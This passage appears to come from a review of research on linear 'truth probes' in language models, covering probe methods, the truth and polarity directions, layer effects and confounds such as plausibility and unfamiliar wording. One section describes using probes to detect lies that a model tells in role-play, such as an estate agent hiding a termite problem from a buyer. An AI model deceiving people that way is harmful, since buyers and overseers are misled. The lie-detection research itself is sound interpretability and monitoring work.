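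The distinction matters when researchers want to change an activation. "Paris is in Japan" was at (1, 2) and "Paris is in France" at (4, 1). Adding (3, −1) moves the false statement onto the true one. Adding (2, −2), a shift along the logistic direction, moves it to (3, 0). The logistic probe gives (3, 0) and (4, 1) the same score, but no statement in the example has an activation at (3, 0), and the rest of the model may not treat it as true.

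The research group EleutherAI gave a more general argument for difference-in-means in *diff in means*, a blog post responding to Marks and Tegmark. The group had already proved that neutralising the difference-in-means direction is both necessary and sufficient to erase all linearly readable information about a yes-no concept. In the post, it argued that interventions along this direction are also optimal in the worst case.

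How much logistic regression and difference-in-means disagree depends on the data. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), the two methods' directions for compassion and honesty had an average cosine of 0.94 to 0.99 in three of four comparisons. In the fourth, for honesty in a Qwen model, the classes overlapped more and the cosine was 0.80. Logistic regression can still be the better choice for classification alone. When *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) compared four kinds of truth probe, logistic regression and support vector machines (also linear) were the most accurate, while difference-in-means did reasonably well.

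### Transfer from numbers to Spanish

Marks and Tegmark trained probes on statements about cities or on "larger than" statements, with and without the opposite statements, and tested them on all the other true/false datasets. They used logistic regression, difference-in-means and, when the training data paired statements with their opposites, CCS. With all three methods, probes trained on "larger than" and "smaller than" statements classified Spanish translations as true or false with over 95% accuracy in both the 13B and the 70B model.

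Number comparisons and translations have little in common except that some are true and some are false. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tested this with a classifier trained only on the words of the number comparisons. It scored 49% on Spanish translations, while the published probes scored 97% in both models, so shared wording cannot explain the probes' transfer from comparisons to translations.

In the same re-examination, probes trained only on "larger than" failed to generalize to "smaller than", scoring 7% in the 13B model and 55% in the 70B model. The words-only classifier scored 0%. It could do well in training by learning that statements with a high first number are usually true, which is the wrong rule for "smaller than". The 13B probe had evidently also learned something that usually gives the wrong answer when the comparison is reversed.

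The 55% is more surprising, because the two datasets separate in the same direction in the plot for the 70B model. The two-feature account suggests that plotting both datasets together brings out a direction they share, while a probe trained only on "larger than" can use the shared feature and the sign-changing one equally well. On "smaller than", the two features then push the probe's scores in opposite directions. A probe can therefore miss a model's general truth direction when the training data do not separate it from other features.

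Adding opposites to the training data improved average accuracy. With cities, most of the gain came on negated Spanish translations, where a probe might improve only because its training data now includes the word "not". The gain from adding "smaller than" is better evidence for the two-feature account, since none of the other test sets resemble number comparisons. However, in a comment on the LessWrong post *how well do truth probes generalise*, one of the two authors noted that adding negated statements usually made transfer to affirmative ones slightly worse in the 13B model. For example, probes trained on cities alone did better on Spanish translations than probes trained on cities and their negations. This also fits the two-feature account, because association matches truth on affirmative statements, so a probe loses useful information when it stops relying on association.

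The post itself describes a broader test on Llama-2-13b-chat, with about 1,500 probes from eight training methods and 18 datasets, many of them question-answering tasks. Among probes from the middle and later layers, 36% recovered more than 80% of the accuracy that the best probe achieved on each test dataset. A difference-in-means probe did best overall, recovering 92.8%. These percentages are higher than the raw accuracies because they are measured relative to the best probe. If the best probe for a two-choice task were only 60% accurate, guessing would recover 83% of that accuracy.

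Two claims in *The Geometry of Truth* were weakened between versions. In the abstract of the 2023 workshop version, Marks and Tegmark stated that language models represent truth linearly and that difference-in-means probes generalise better than others. In the 2024 conference version, they restricted the first claim to models of "sufficient scale" and reported only that difference-in-means probes generalise as well as other methods. In the 7B model, difference-in-means probes did worse than logistic regression and CCS. Probes trained to distinguish likely from unlikely text, a control for plausibility, performed poorly overall.

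### Changing the model's verdict

To test whether the model uses these directions, Marks and Tegmark shifted activations along each of them while the model classified Spanish translations as true or false. These translations were not in any probe's training data. They applied the shift at the last token of the statement and at the full stop, in every layer where patching had shown an effect.

They measured the result with the normalized indirect effect (NIE), on which 0 means no effect and 1 a complete change of verdict. Let PD be the average of P(TRUE) − P(FALSE), with PD⁺ for true statements, PD⁻ for false ones, and an asterisk for the value after the shift. Then

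NIE (false to true) = (PD⁻* − PD⁻) / (PD⁺ − PD⁻)

NIE (true to false) = (PD⁺* − PD⁺) / (PD⁻ − PD⁺)

The value can exceed 1 if the model becomes more confident than it is about ordinary statements.

| Training data | Probe | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Difference-in-means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
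| Cities and negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and negations | Difference-in-means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Cities and negations | CCS | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Larger than | Logistic regression | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Larger than | Difference-in-means | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| Larger and smaller than | Logistic regression | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 1.02 |
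| Larger and smaller than | Difference-in-means | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Larger and smaller than | CCS | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.57 | 1.02 |

With probes trained on the cities dataset, the difference-in-means direction moved the 13B model's output 77% of the way from its value on false statements to its value on true ones, compared with 13% for the logistic direction. Yet the two probes classified Spanish translations about equally well. Difference-in-means had the largest effect in 14 of the table's 16 comparisons between methods. Its lead was large in the 13B model and mostly small in the 70B model.

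Part of this lead comes from the size of the shifts, which Marks and Tegmark set using each probe's own scores. The difference-in-means shift is the whole difference between the average false and true activations. A shift along any other direction is only the component of that difference along that direction, so it is always shorter. If the cosine between the logistic and difference-in-means directions were 0.2, the logistic shift would be one fifth as long.

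In another experiment, on the original LLaMA-13B, Marks and Tegmark shifted activations in only one layer and multiplied each shift by whatever factor worked best. The directions were trained on the cities dataset. For false statements, the average P(TRUE) − P(FALSE) started at −0.45 and rose to 0.23 with the logistic direction and 0.25 with difference-in-means, but the logistic shift needed a factor of 15, compared with 4 for difference-in-means. For true statements, the average P(FALSE) − P(TRUE) started at −0.55 and rose to 0.77 with difference-in-means but only 0.01 with the logistic direction. Shift size therefore explains only part of the difference between the methods. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?* proposes a fairer comparison, in which researchers adjust every shift until it changes the model's predictions on neutral sentences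 by the same amount.

One reproduction obtained results similar to the main intervention result. *MURANO* (2026), which presents a software tool for such experiments, repeated the 13B intervention with difference-in-means probes trained on cities and their negations. The effects were 0.88 and 0.98, against the original 0.85 and 0.97. Probe accuracies matched less closely, differing by up to 10.5 percentage points.

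Marks and Tegmark could not explain how adding opposites to the training data changed the effects of their difference-in-means interventions. For cities, the false-to-true effect rose from 0.58 to 0.81 in the 70B model. For number comparisons, it fell from 0.71 to 0.26 in the 13B model, even though the probes became more accurate on Spanish translations. On the two-feature account, pooling opposites should remove the sign-changing feature and leave the truth component of the shift intact. The drop suggests either that the sign-changing feature from number comparisons also influences how the model judges translations, or that the account needs more than two features.

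The interventions are strong evidence that these directions affect a model's answer when it is prompted to label a statement TRUE or FALSE. They do not test whether the directions also influence what a model writes when it isn't asked to judge whether a statement is true.

Marks and Tegmark name two limits of their study. It used simple, uncontroversial statements, which make it difficult to separate truth from common belief. It also covered only LLaMA-2 models, so some of the results may not apply to other language models.

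## The two-dimensional truth subspace and the role of layers, 2024–2026

Marks and Tegmark had only plots to support their guess that a model's activations contain both a truth feature and a feature that changes sign under negation. In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler turned a similar idea into an equation and fitted it to six models from the LLaMA, Gemma and Mistral families. They used it to explain why probes trained on affirmative statements fail on negated ones, and to build a lie detector. In 2026, Poulis and colleagues measured the same two directions at every layer of one model and found that their relative strength changes with depth.

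### An equation with two truth directions

Bürger and colleagues collected affirmative statements on six topics: city locations, Spanish translations, chemical symbols, classes of animals, home countries of inventors, and miscellaneous scientific facts. They paired each dataset with a version negated using "not" and recorded the activation at each statement's last token. Most of their results come from layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, where the activations for true and false statements were furthest apart relative to the spread within each class.

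Their equation approximates an activation a as

a ≈ μ + τ t_G + τ p t_P

Here τ is the truth label, 1 for true and −1 for false, and p is the polarity, 1 for affirmative and −1 for negated. The vector μ is the mean activation of the statement's dataset. The general truth direction t_G and the polarity-sensitive direction t_P are the same for all statements.

| Statement | τ | p | Predicted a − μ |
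|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 1 | 1 | t_G + t_P |
| Paris is in Japan | −1 | 1 | −t_G − t_P |
| Paris is not in Japan | 1 | −1 | t_G − t_P |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | −t_G + t_P |

The sign of t_P is the product τp, which is positive for both statements that pair Paris with France, so t_P behaves like the association feature in Marks and Tegmark's account. It does not indicate whether a sentence contains "not". That word shifts true and false statements alike, and μ absorbs the shift because each dataset has a single polarity.

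To fit the equation, Bürger and colleagues choose the t_G and t_P that minimise the squared distance between predicted and actual activations, summed over all statements. If the data contain equal numbers of true and false statements in each polarity, the solution reduces to two averages:

t_G = average of τ(a − μ)

t_P = average of τp(a − μ)

t_G is half the difference between the mean activation for true statements and the mean activation for false ones. On balanced data, it is therefore the difference-in-means direction that Marks and Tegmark had already used on statements pooled with their negations.

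Bürger and colleagues tested the fit by estimating both directions from five topics and measuring how well each separated true from false statements on the sixth. The AUROC along t_G was close to 1 for both affirmative and negated statements. Along t_P, it was close to 1 for affirmative statements and close to 0 for negated ones, as the equation predicts.

### Why affirmative training fails on negations

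Suppose a difference-in-means probe trains only on affirmative statements. According to the equation, the centred true activations average t_G + t_P and the false ones −t_G − t_P, so the probe's direction is proportional to t_G + t_P. Its score for another affirmative statement is

τ (t_G + t_P) · (t_G + t_P) = τ |t_G + t_P|²

This always has the same sign as τ, so the probe is right. For a negated statement, the score is

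τ (t_G − t_P) · (t_G + t_P) = τ (|t_G|² − |t_P|²)

The cross terms cancel, so this holds whatever the angle between the two directions. The outcome depends only on which vector is longer. If t_G has length 3 and t_P has length 1, a true negated statement scores 8 and a false one −8, and the probe works. If the lengths are swapped, the scores become −8 and 8, and the probe classifies every true negation as false. If the lengths are equal, both scores are 0. Real activations scatter around the predicted values, so a probe will also be close to guessing when the lengths are similar.

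At layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, the probe performed close to chance. True and false affirmative statements separated, with a small overlap, along the direction learned from affirmative data, but true and false negated statements did not. Levinstein and Herrmann's results on negations were mostly somewhat below 50%, which could fit either a slightly longer t_P or a misplaced cut-off.

Features other than t_P can also produce an inversion. In *How High Is 0.6?*, a words-only classifier trained on the affirmative city statements scored 35% on the negated ones, so a score below 50% is not enough to show that a probe has found t_P. On the same test, Marks and Tegmark's published probes scored 75% in the 13B model and 37% in the 70B model, so a larger model does not always do better.

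### How many dimensions truth has

If negation adds a second direction, other kinds of sentence might add more. Bürger and colleagues looked for additional directions with PCA. Before running it, they removed most of the variation unrelated to truth by subtracting each dataset's mean and then averaging its activations for true and false statements separately, which left two points per dataset.

With the six affirmative datasets, the first principal component explained about 60% of the remaining variance, far more than any other. With the negated datasets included, the first two components together explained more than 60%. Their cosine similarities with t_G and t_P were 0.98 and 0.97, respectively, so PCA recovered almost the same plane without using the equation.

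If each of the 12 datasets had its own truth direction, all of equal length and perpendicular to one another, two components would explain only a sixth of the variance. The shared plane is real by this standard, but it leaves up to 40% of the truth-related variance unexplained. In the original activations, before averaging, the two components explained only about 10% of the variance, because most differences between activations have nothing to do with truth.

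Adding conjunctions, disjunctions and German translations did not produce a prominent third component. Bürger and colleagues also trained single directions on a growing mix of statements. A direction learned from affirmative city statements worked on affirmative scientific facts but not on negated ones. Adding negated city statements to the training data fixed this and also improved results on conjunctions and disjunctions. Training on conjunctions and disjunctions as well helped only marginally.

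They then removed the plane from the activations and trained new directions on what was left. These directions still separated true from false city statements, which suggests that the model also has features that correlate with truth within one topic. In the remaining activations, a direction trained on affirmative and negated city statements failed on other topics, but one whose training data also included conjunctions worked on conjunctions and disjunctions about other topics. Some shared structure therefore exists outside the plane, though it accounts for little of the variance.

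True and false number comparisons, however, separated along t_G but not along t_P, both with "larger than" (as in "Fifty-one is larger than sixty-seven") and with "smaller than". The model evidently did not represent "smaller than" as a negation of "larger than". If the sign-changing feature that Marks and Tegmark proposed for number comparisons exists in this model, it is not t_P. Bürger and colleagues say they describe the plane with t_G and t_P, instead of one direction for affirmative statements and another for negated ones, because some statements, such as these comparisons, fall into neither category.

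Researchers have found more than two truth directions by intervening on model activations. In *From Directions to Cones*, Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025) asked Qwen and Gemma models to answer "Yes" or "No" to affirmative statements about cities, elements and animals. They searched for sets of perpendicular vectors such that adding a vector to a false statement's activations produces "Yes", removing it from a true statement's activations produces "No", and neither change affects unrelated text much. In Qwen2.5-7B, random mixtures of five such vectors flipped every answer. In Gemma-2-2B, the rate fell from 100% with two vectors to 27% with five.

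This does not mean that truth has five dimensions in Qwen2.5-7B, because Yu and colleagues optimised the vectors to change answers, whereas t_G and t_P describe how activations differ between true and false statements. In their prompts, "Yes" was also the right answer to every true statement, so a vector that only makes the model agree would meet the first two requirements. Questions whose correct answer is "No" when the statement is true would remove this problem, but negated statements would not.

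### What "universal" meant

In the title *Truth is Universal*, Bürger and colleagues use "universal" as interpretability researchers often do, to mean that a structure recurs across different models, not that one direction separates all truths from all falsehoods. They fitted the equation separately to LLaMA3-8B in its base and instruction-tuned versions, LLaMA2-13B-chat, Mistral-7B-Instruct, Gemma-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-27B-Instruct, and found a similar plane in each. They did not transfer a direction from one model to another.

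They also state that their analysis shows only that the truth subspace is at least two-dimensional, and they limit the claim of universality to those two dimensions. Other kinds of statements might reveal further structure that differs between models. The models also differed within those two dimensions. In Gemma-7B, t_G alone separated true from false statements less well, and a classifier that also used t_P could have been much more accurate.

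*Social Priors* (2026) found the general direction in a fourth model family by fitting the same equation to Qwen3-32B at layer 49, using city statements, Spanish translations and their negations. The AUROC along t_G was 1.0 for both polarities. On 200 held-out statements, the same direction had an AUROC between 0.94 and 1.00 in 15 fine-tuned models. It ranked statements better than it classified them. At a threshold that accepted 1% of false statements, only half of the true ones were correctly classified in the median model.

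### A classifier built on the general direction

Bürger and colleagues turned their analysis into a classifier called TTPD, for Training of Truth and Polarity Direction. It first estimates t_G from affirmative and negated statements. It then uses logistic regression to find a polarity direction, here written q, that separates affirmative statements from negated ones regardless of whether they are true. Finally, it projects each activation onto t_G and q and fits a second logistic regression to the two resulting numbers:

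p(true) = σ(α t_G · a + β q · a + c)

Affirmative and negated statements need slightly different cut-offs along t_G, and the term with q provides them. The classifier does not use t_P. To benefit from t_P, it would have to reverse the projection's sign for negated statements, which requires multiplying one feature by another, and a linear classifier can't do that. TTPD is a linear probe with a single direction, αt_G + βq, even though the analysis behind it found a plane.

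*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) gives an algorithm for TTPD that differs from that of Bürger and colleagues. It uses least squares to predict the truth labels from the activations, while Bürger and colleagues predict the activations from the labels. The first method yields a filter and the second a pattern, and the two can point in different directions.

Bürger and colleagues compared TTPD with three other methods, all trained on both affirmative and negated statements. The table gives each method's average accuracy on topics left out of training and on the role-play replies described below. The ranges are standard deviations over repeated training runs.

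| Method | Unseen topics | Role-play replies |
|---|---|---|
| TTPD | 93.9 ± 0.2% | 93.8 ± 1.5% |
| Difference-in-means | 92.2 ± 0.4% | 90.5 ± 1.5% |
| Logistic regression | 94.6 ± 0.7% | 79 ± 8% |
| CCS | 84.8 ± 6.4% | 73 ± 12% |

Ordinary logistic regression did as well as TTPD on unseen topics. Once the training data included negations, explicitly separating t_G from t_P brought no gain there. TTPD did better on material that differed more from the training data. It was more accurate than logistic regression and CCS on conjunctions and disjunctions, and it lost only a few percentage points when the statements were in German. It scored 98–99% on number comparisons, while logistic regression averaged 90–92% and varied much more between training runs.

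Many of TTPD's errors came from the cut-off. Its errors on city statements were all false statements labelled true, about 200 of them, such as "The city of Bijie is in Indonesia", even though t_G separated true and false city statements perfectly. For statements about inventors, the direction itself failed to separate true from false. One example is "Gideon Sundback did not live in the U.S.", which the dataset labels true. The model may not know where some of these people lived.

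### The test on role-played lies

To test whether the classifiers could recognise lies, Bürger and colleagues used 26 role-play scenarios from earlier work on lie detection, each in two versions. In one scenario, LLaMA3-8B-Instruct plays an estate agent, and a buyer asks about bugs. The house has no pests in the first version, while in the second it has a hidden termite problem and the agent badly needs the sale. The model generated four replies to each of the 52 prompts, and the researchers kept only the first sentence of each reply. The classifiers, which had been trained only on simple factual statements, were applied to the activation at the last token of that sentence.

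The reply "No, there are no bug issues" is truthful in the first version and a lie in the second, so a classifier can't distinguish the two cases from the reply's plausibility alone and has to use information from the prompt.

Bürger sorted the 208 replies by hand. He judged 55 to be clearly truthful and 49 to be clear lies, and the headline accuracy of 93.8% covers only these 104. Another 23 were ambiguous but more or less truthful, 18 were ambiguous lies, and 63 fit no category. In one ambiguous lie, the agent admits to "a minor issue with termites about a year ago". TTPD correctly classified 97% of the clearly truthful replies and 91% of the clear lies, but only 59% of the ambiguous lies. Logistic regression correctly classified 57% of the clear lies and 68% of the ambiguous ones.

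The standard deviations in the table understate the uncertainty because they reflect only the choice of training data. With 104 replies, an accuracy of 94% has a standard error of more than two percentage points, and replies to the same prompt are not independent. The small gap between TTPD and difference-in-means is therefore weak evidence that either method is better. The gap to logistic regression is larger and also appears in how well the directions rank lies against truthful replies, with an AUROC of about 1.00 along t_G and 0.86 along the logistic direction. Bürger and colleagues suspect that logistic regression generalises worse because it learns the direction and the cut-off at the same time.

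A more serious problem is that the two versions of a scenario differ in more than whether the model lies. Only one contains an incentive to lie and a fact worth hiding, so a classifier could detect these features of the prompt instead of the false reply. Bürger and colleagues checked the six replies in which the model had answered honestly despite the incentive. TTPD labelled 82% of them truthful on average and difference-in-means labelled all of them truthful, whereas a detector of incentives would have labelled most of them lies. This makes a pure incentive detector unlikely, but six replies are too few to show how much the incentive contributes to the scores. Later studies tested probes on more varied forms of deception.

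### How the balance changes with depth

Bürger and colleagues analysed one layer per model. Poulis and colleagues repeated the variance calculation across the layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a close successor of LLaMA3-8B-Instruct. At layer 7, t_P explained about 38% of the truth-related variance and t_G about 10%. At layer 12, each explained about 33%. By layer 16, t_G explained more than t_P, whose share was falling.

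These shares can roughly stand in for squared lengths in the derivation because, if t_G and t_P are perpendicular, the truth-related variance along each is proportional to its squared length. The total variance changes from layer to layer, so the comparison makes sense only within a layer.

At layer 7, a probe trained on affirmative statements should give true affirmative statements a score proportional to 0.10 + 0.38 = 0.48 and true negated statements a score proportional to 0.10 − 0.38 = −0.28. The gap between true and false statements should therefore be more than half as wide for negated statements as for affirmative ones, but with false negated statements scoring higher than true ones. This fits the AUROC near 0 that Poulis and colleagues measured on negated city statements in layers 4 to 10. At layer 12, the predicted score for negated statements is 0, which fits Bürger and colleagues'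 finding that their affirmative direction did not separate true from false negated statements at that layer of the earlier model. In later layers the score should be positive, and the probes did transfer well there.

The agreement is encouraging because Poulis and colleagues measured transfer separately from the variance shares. It is inexact because they used logistic regression, whose direction can differ from t_G + t_P.

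They conclude that early probes mainly capture sentence polarity and that the model has not yet computed truth at that stage. The first conclusion needs qualifying, because early probes almost perfectly separate pairs such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Japan". Polarity alone could not distinguish these sentences, since both are affirmative. The probes capture something closer to whether the city and the country belong together, regardless of whether the sentence contains "not".

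t_G may grow later because the model has to compute it from two earlier results. The model can look up whether Paris and France match, which gives τp, and detect the word "not", which gives p. Truth is the product of the two (τp × p = τ). No weighted sum of τp and p equals τ for all four kinds of statement, so the model needs a nonlinear step to combine them. On this account, t_P is an intermediate result and t_G is the result after negation. The variance shares are compatible with this account, but they do not show that the model computes truth this way.

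An intervention on the same model gives some support for the timing. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) removed a direction associated with negation from one layer at a time and measured how far each model's answers shifted. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the effect peaked at layer 13, right after t_G and t_P are equally strong. It peaked at layer 18 in Gemma 3-4B and Qwen3.5-9B and at layer 25 in Gemma 3-12B. The sweep was exploratory and concerned answers to benchmark questions, not the truth of bare statements.

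### Is the plane only a stage of processing?

Poulis and colleagues infer from the changing shares that the two-dimensional subspace is a temporary step on the way to the model's final representation, and that truth directions do not have this structure in general. This is plausible because Bürger and colleagues looked for the layer where true and false statements lie furthest apart within each dataset. In their equation, half the distance between the two classes is |t_G + t_P| for affirmative statements and |t_G − t_P| for negated ones. If the directions are perpendicular, the square of either is |t_G|² + |t_P|², so both directions count equally toward the criterion. Using it will tend to lead to a layer where both are strong, even if t_G stands out more clearly a few layers later.

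The two papers conflict less than this conclusion suggests. Bürger and colleagues claimed that the plane recurs across models, not that it has the same shape at every layer. A plane that appears only at some layers would still be universal in their sense if many models had it. Poulis and colleagues' result does limit what can be concluded from the plane. At layer 12, a probe trained on affirmative statements fails on negated city statements, but a few layers later a probe trained on the same affirmative statements succeeds. The failure therefore depends on the layer, and researchers who examine only one layer can easily mistake it for a fixed property of how the model represents truth.

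The best layer also depends on the type of statement. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) found that accuracy in LLaMA-3.1-8B peaked at layer 16 on conjunctions, disjunctions and open-domain facts, two layers later than on simple templates. In Gemma-2-9B, TTPD's accuracy did not level off until layer 21.

It is less certain whether t_G takes over by the middle of every model. Poulis and colleagues report the shares for only one model, and none of the four models in their study has more than 9 billion parameters. The failures Levinstein and Herrmann found are also hard to reconcile with this account, because they occurred in the last nine layers of a 60-layer model, long after t_G should have taken over. However, Levinstein and Herrmann used an older model and nonlinear probes, and a misplaced cut-off may partly explain the failures. *Probing the Geometry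 of Truth* proposes that generalisation across negation depends more on the model than on the probe.

*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026), a non-peer-reviewed preprint on small models by an independent researcher, points to a later crossover or none. Vicidomini tested Qwen2.5-1.5B at layer 14, about halfway through the model. A direction learned from affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on other affirmative statements but 0.079 on negated ones, where t_G reached 0.954. The affirmative and negated truth directions had a cosine similarity of −0.415. By the derivation, a negative cosine means that t_P is longer than t_G, here by a factor of about 1.6 if the two are perpendicular. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, t_G already leads at the corresponding depth. Vicidomini reports this polarity analysis for only one model, so it can't show whether size, training or model family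 explains the difference.

Neither Bürger and colleagues nor Poulis and colleagues tested whether a model uses t_G when it answers. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, gives a reason not to assume that it does. He compared six base models with their post-trained versions, which had been trained further to act as assistants. In every model, probes trained on negated city statements could decode their truth almost perfectly at two thirds of the model's depth. Yet several base models did poorly when asked whether such statements were true, and post-training corrected their answers.

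To find where the improvement arose, Laubrock copied activations between the two versions of a model. From the middle layers onward, copying activations at the tokens after the statement transferred the improvement, while activations at the statement itself mattered only in earlier layers. These base models had information about whether a negated statement was true, but did not use it well at the later tokens, where they produce the answer.

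## Truth, plausibility or familiar wording, 2023–2026

Negated sentences also help test whether a truth probe detects truth or merely text to which the model assigns a high probability. Language models learn to predict text, so their activations must carry information about probability, and in simple affirmative statements the true ending is usually the probable one. Marks and Tegmark correlated each statement's truth label with the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigned to the statement.

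| Dataset | Correlation between truth and log probability | Estimated AUROC of log probability alone |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| Spanish translations | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Negated cities | −0.63 | 0.13 |
| Negated translations | −0.89 | 0.00 |

The last column estimates how well a detector would do if it ranked statements by log probability alone. The estimate assumes equal numbers of true and false statements, whose log probabilities follow bell curves of the same width.

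The correlation changes sign because "not" has as little effect on the ending the model predicts as on word association. After "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B still assigns "France" the highest probability of any country. A probability detector would therefore rank most negated statements backwards, as t_P does. Because t_G ranks them correctly, it can't simply measure how probable a text is.

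The correlations also weaken a well-known result, in which probes trained on number comparisons classified Spanish translations as true or false with over 95% accuracy. Truth and probability almost coincide in the translation dataset, so a probe that had learned probability could also have scored well. Negated translations are a stricter test of whether a probe has learned truth rather than probability.

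### Probes trained on likely text

Marks and Tegmark also trained probes directly on text probability. They had LLaMA-13B generate 10,000 passages of up to 100 tokens without a prompt, and ended each with either the most probable next token or the 100th most probable. A passage about the market for knitwear ends in "outlook for" and is labeled likely, while a programming question ends in "I have installed python 3.7 together" and is labeled unlikely. The labels don't depend on whether the text is true, so a probe trained on them can only learn to detect probability.

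These probes were accurate on Spanish translations, but they did worse than chance on datasets where truth and probability are negatively correlated. Marks and Tegmark concluded that the models linearly represent information about truth that goes beyond the plausibility of text.

The control covers only one kind of plausibility, because its labels depend on the last token. A passage can end in an expected word and still describe something far-fetched. *Is This Just Fantasy?* (2025) found a direction in model activations that runs between improbable and probable events. Positions along it correlated well with people's ratings of how likely the events were. Researchers need surprising truths and believable falsehoods to separate this kind of plausibility from truth. Negation does not separate them, since "Paris is not in France" is both false and hard to believe.

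As they had done with the truth probes, Marks and Tegmark used the likely-text probes' directions to shift activations while the model judged Spanish translations, but they could not explain the result.

| Training data and probe | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely text, logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
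| Likely text, difference-in-means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |
| Cities, difference-in-means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |

In the 13B model, the difference-in-means direction computed from likely text moved the answers on false statements 70% of the way to those on true ones, almost as far as the direction computed from city statements. Marks and Tegmark suggested that the 0.95 correlation between truth and probability in the Spanish dataset might explain this. If the model uses probability as evidence of truth, making a translation seem more probable would also make the model more likely to label it true.

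A large effect on these translations is therefore weak evidence that a direction represents truth. The effects from true to false are more informative, because the city direction did much better there than the likely-text direction in both models. Intervening on negated translations would be more informative still, because the false ones are more probable than the true ones, but Marks and Tegmark report results only for affirmative translations.

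### Typos, Yoda's word order and translation

A truth direction might also depend on familiar wording in another way. Even if a probe does not confuse truth with probability, the model may separate true from false only when a statement resembles its training text. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tested this on ten models from the Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. They used Azaria and Mitchell's true and false statements and three sets of questions with right and wrong answers, and altered them in five ways:

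- They made one to five random character changes.
- They inserted stray punctuation marks, at intervals ranging from every 25 characters to every 5.
- They rearranged sentences into the word order of the *Star Wars* character Yoda, as in "Much to learn, you still have."
- They translated the text into French and Spanish by machine.
- They negated statements and reversed the labels.

They measured unfamiliarity by perplexity, which is high when the model finds a text surprising:

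perplexity = exp(−average log probability of each token given the earlier ones)

A perplexity of 10 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between ten equally likely tokens. To check the measure, Haller and colleagues used an OLMo model, whose training data are public. The more often a dataset's six-token sequences appeared in the training data, the lower its perplexity tended to be (a correlation of −0.69).

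Haller and colleagues trained a new probe on each altered dataset, so a probe's failure to transfer cannot explain a low score. They took low scores as evidence that the model's activations no longer separated true statements from false ones.

For Llama 3.1 8B, a linear probe, a nonlinear probe and the model's own answers each had an AUROC of at least 0.96 on the original true/false statements. All three scores fell as perplexity rose. The table gives the slope of AUROC against perplexity for several models, where a more negative slope means a steeper decline.

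| Model | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe | Model's own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | −0.98 | −1.53 | −0.37 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.46 | −0.43 | −0.64 |
| OLMo 2 13B | −0.69 | −0.62 | −0.70 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.11 | −0.17 | −0.19 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.00 | −0.07 | −0.08 |

Haller and colleagues call these slopes standardised, but a fully standardised slope with one predictor cannot be below −1, and one of theirs is −5.30. The slopes are useful for comparing methods within a model, but they do not measure how many points of AUROC were lost. A slope near zero may also reflect a low starting AUROC rather than robustness. Haller and colleagues left Llama 3.2 1B out of their comparison of model sizes because its AUROC started at only 0.59 and had little room to fall. The Gemma 3 4B linear probe's slope of exactly zero is consistent with the same problem.

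Haller and colleagues repeated the test using only questions that Llama 3.1 8B had answered correctly from MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark. AUROC was higher than on the full set but fell at least as steeply, so knowing the answer did not make the model's representations more robust.

Haller and colleagues conclude that models rely on superficial resemblance to their training data to determine whether a statement is true. The evidence supports a weaker claim, that truth becomes harder to decode when the wording is unusual. The probes may fail because the model can no longer extract the meaning of a garbled sentence. Some alterations may also change the meaning, since a random character change in "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1" could replace the 1. They also chose the best layer using the original statements and kept it for the altered ones, although unusual sentences may take more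 layers to process.

The 70B model's results are the hardest to reconcile with their conclusion. Its probes deteriorated much faster than its own answers, so the model could still judge many altered statements that the probes could no longer classify. The information must have been available somewhere in the model, though perhaps not at the token and layer that the probes read. Marks and Tegmark had found that LLaMA-2-70B gathers information at the end of a statement less consistently than the 13B model.

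Perplexity doesn't explain every result. Translation barely raised perplexity for Llama 3.1 8B but reduced AUROC more than expected from the other changes in perplexity. The classifier in *Truth is Universal*, by contrast, lost only a few percentage points on German statements. Negation changed neither perplexity nor the AUROC of the retrained probes. Levinstein and Herrmann's failures on negated sentences were therefore probably due to their probes, since the activations can still separate true negations from false ones.

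### Statements that are neither true nor false for the model

A probe with a single direction gives every text a score, including texts on subjects the model has learned nothing about. If such a text gets a low score, the probe may be detecting unfamiliar content instead of falsehood. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested this by adding statements with invented names, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", to true and false statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. They labelled the added statements "neither" because no model could have learned whether Staakess is in Marbate.

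Researchers used conformal prediction to let difference-in-means and TTPD probes abstain. This procedure turns a probe's score into a set of labels that contains the correct one with at least a chosen probability. A statement counted as "neither" if its set was empty or contained both "true" and "false". Across 16 models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters, the probes still often labelled invented statements true or false with confidence.

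Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad then built a probe with three classes. They also dropped the assumption that the last token carries the signal. In "The city of Riga is in Latvia", no token before "Latvia" can reveal whether the statement is true. For each class, their method works in three steps:

1. It trains a linear classifier on whole sentences, represented as collections of token activations, to find the tokens that best mark the class.
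2. It gives a positive label to the highest-scoring tokens, provided they belong to the ending that settles the statement's truth.
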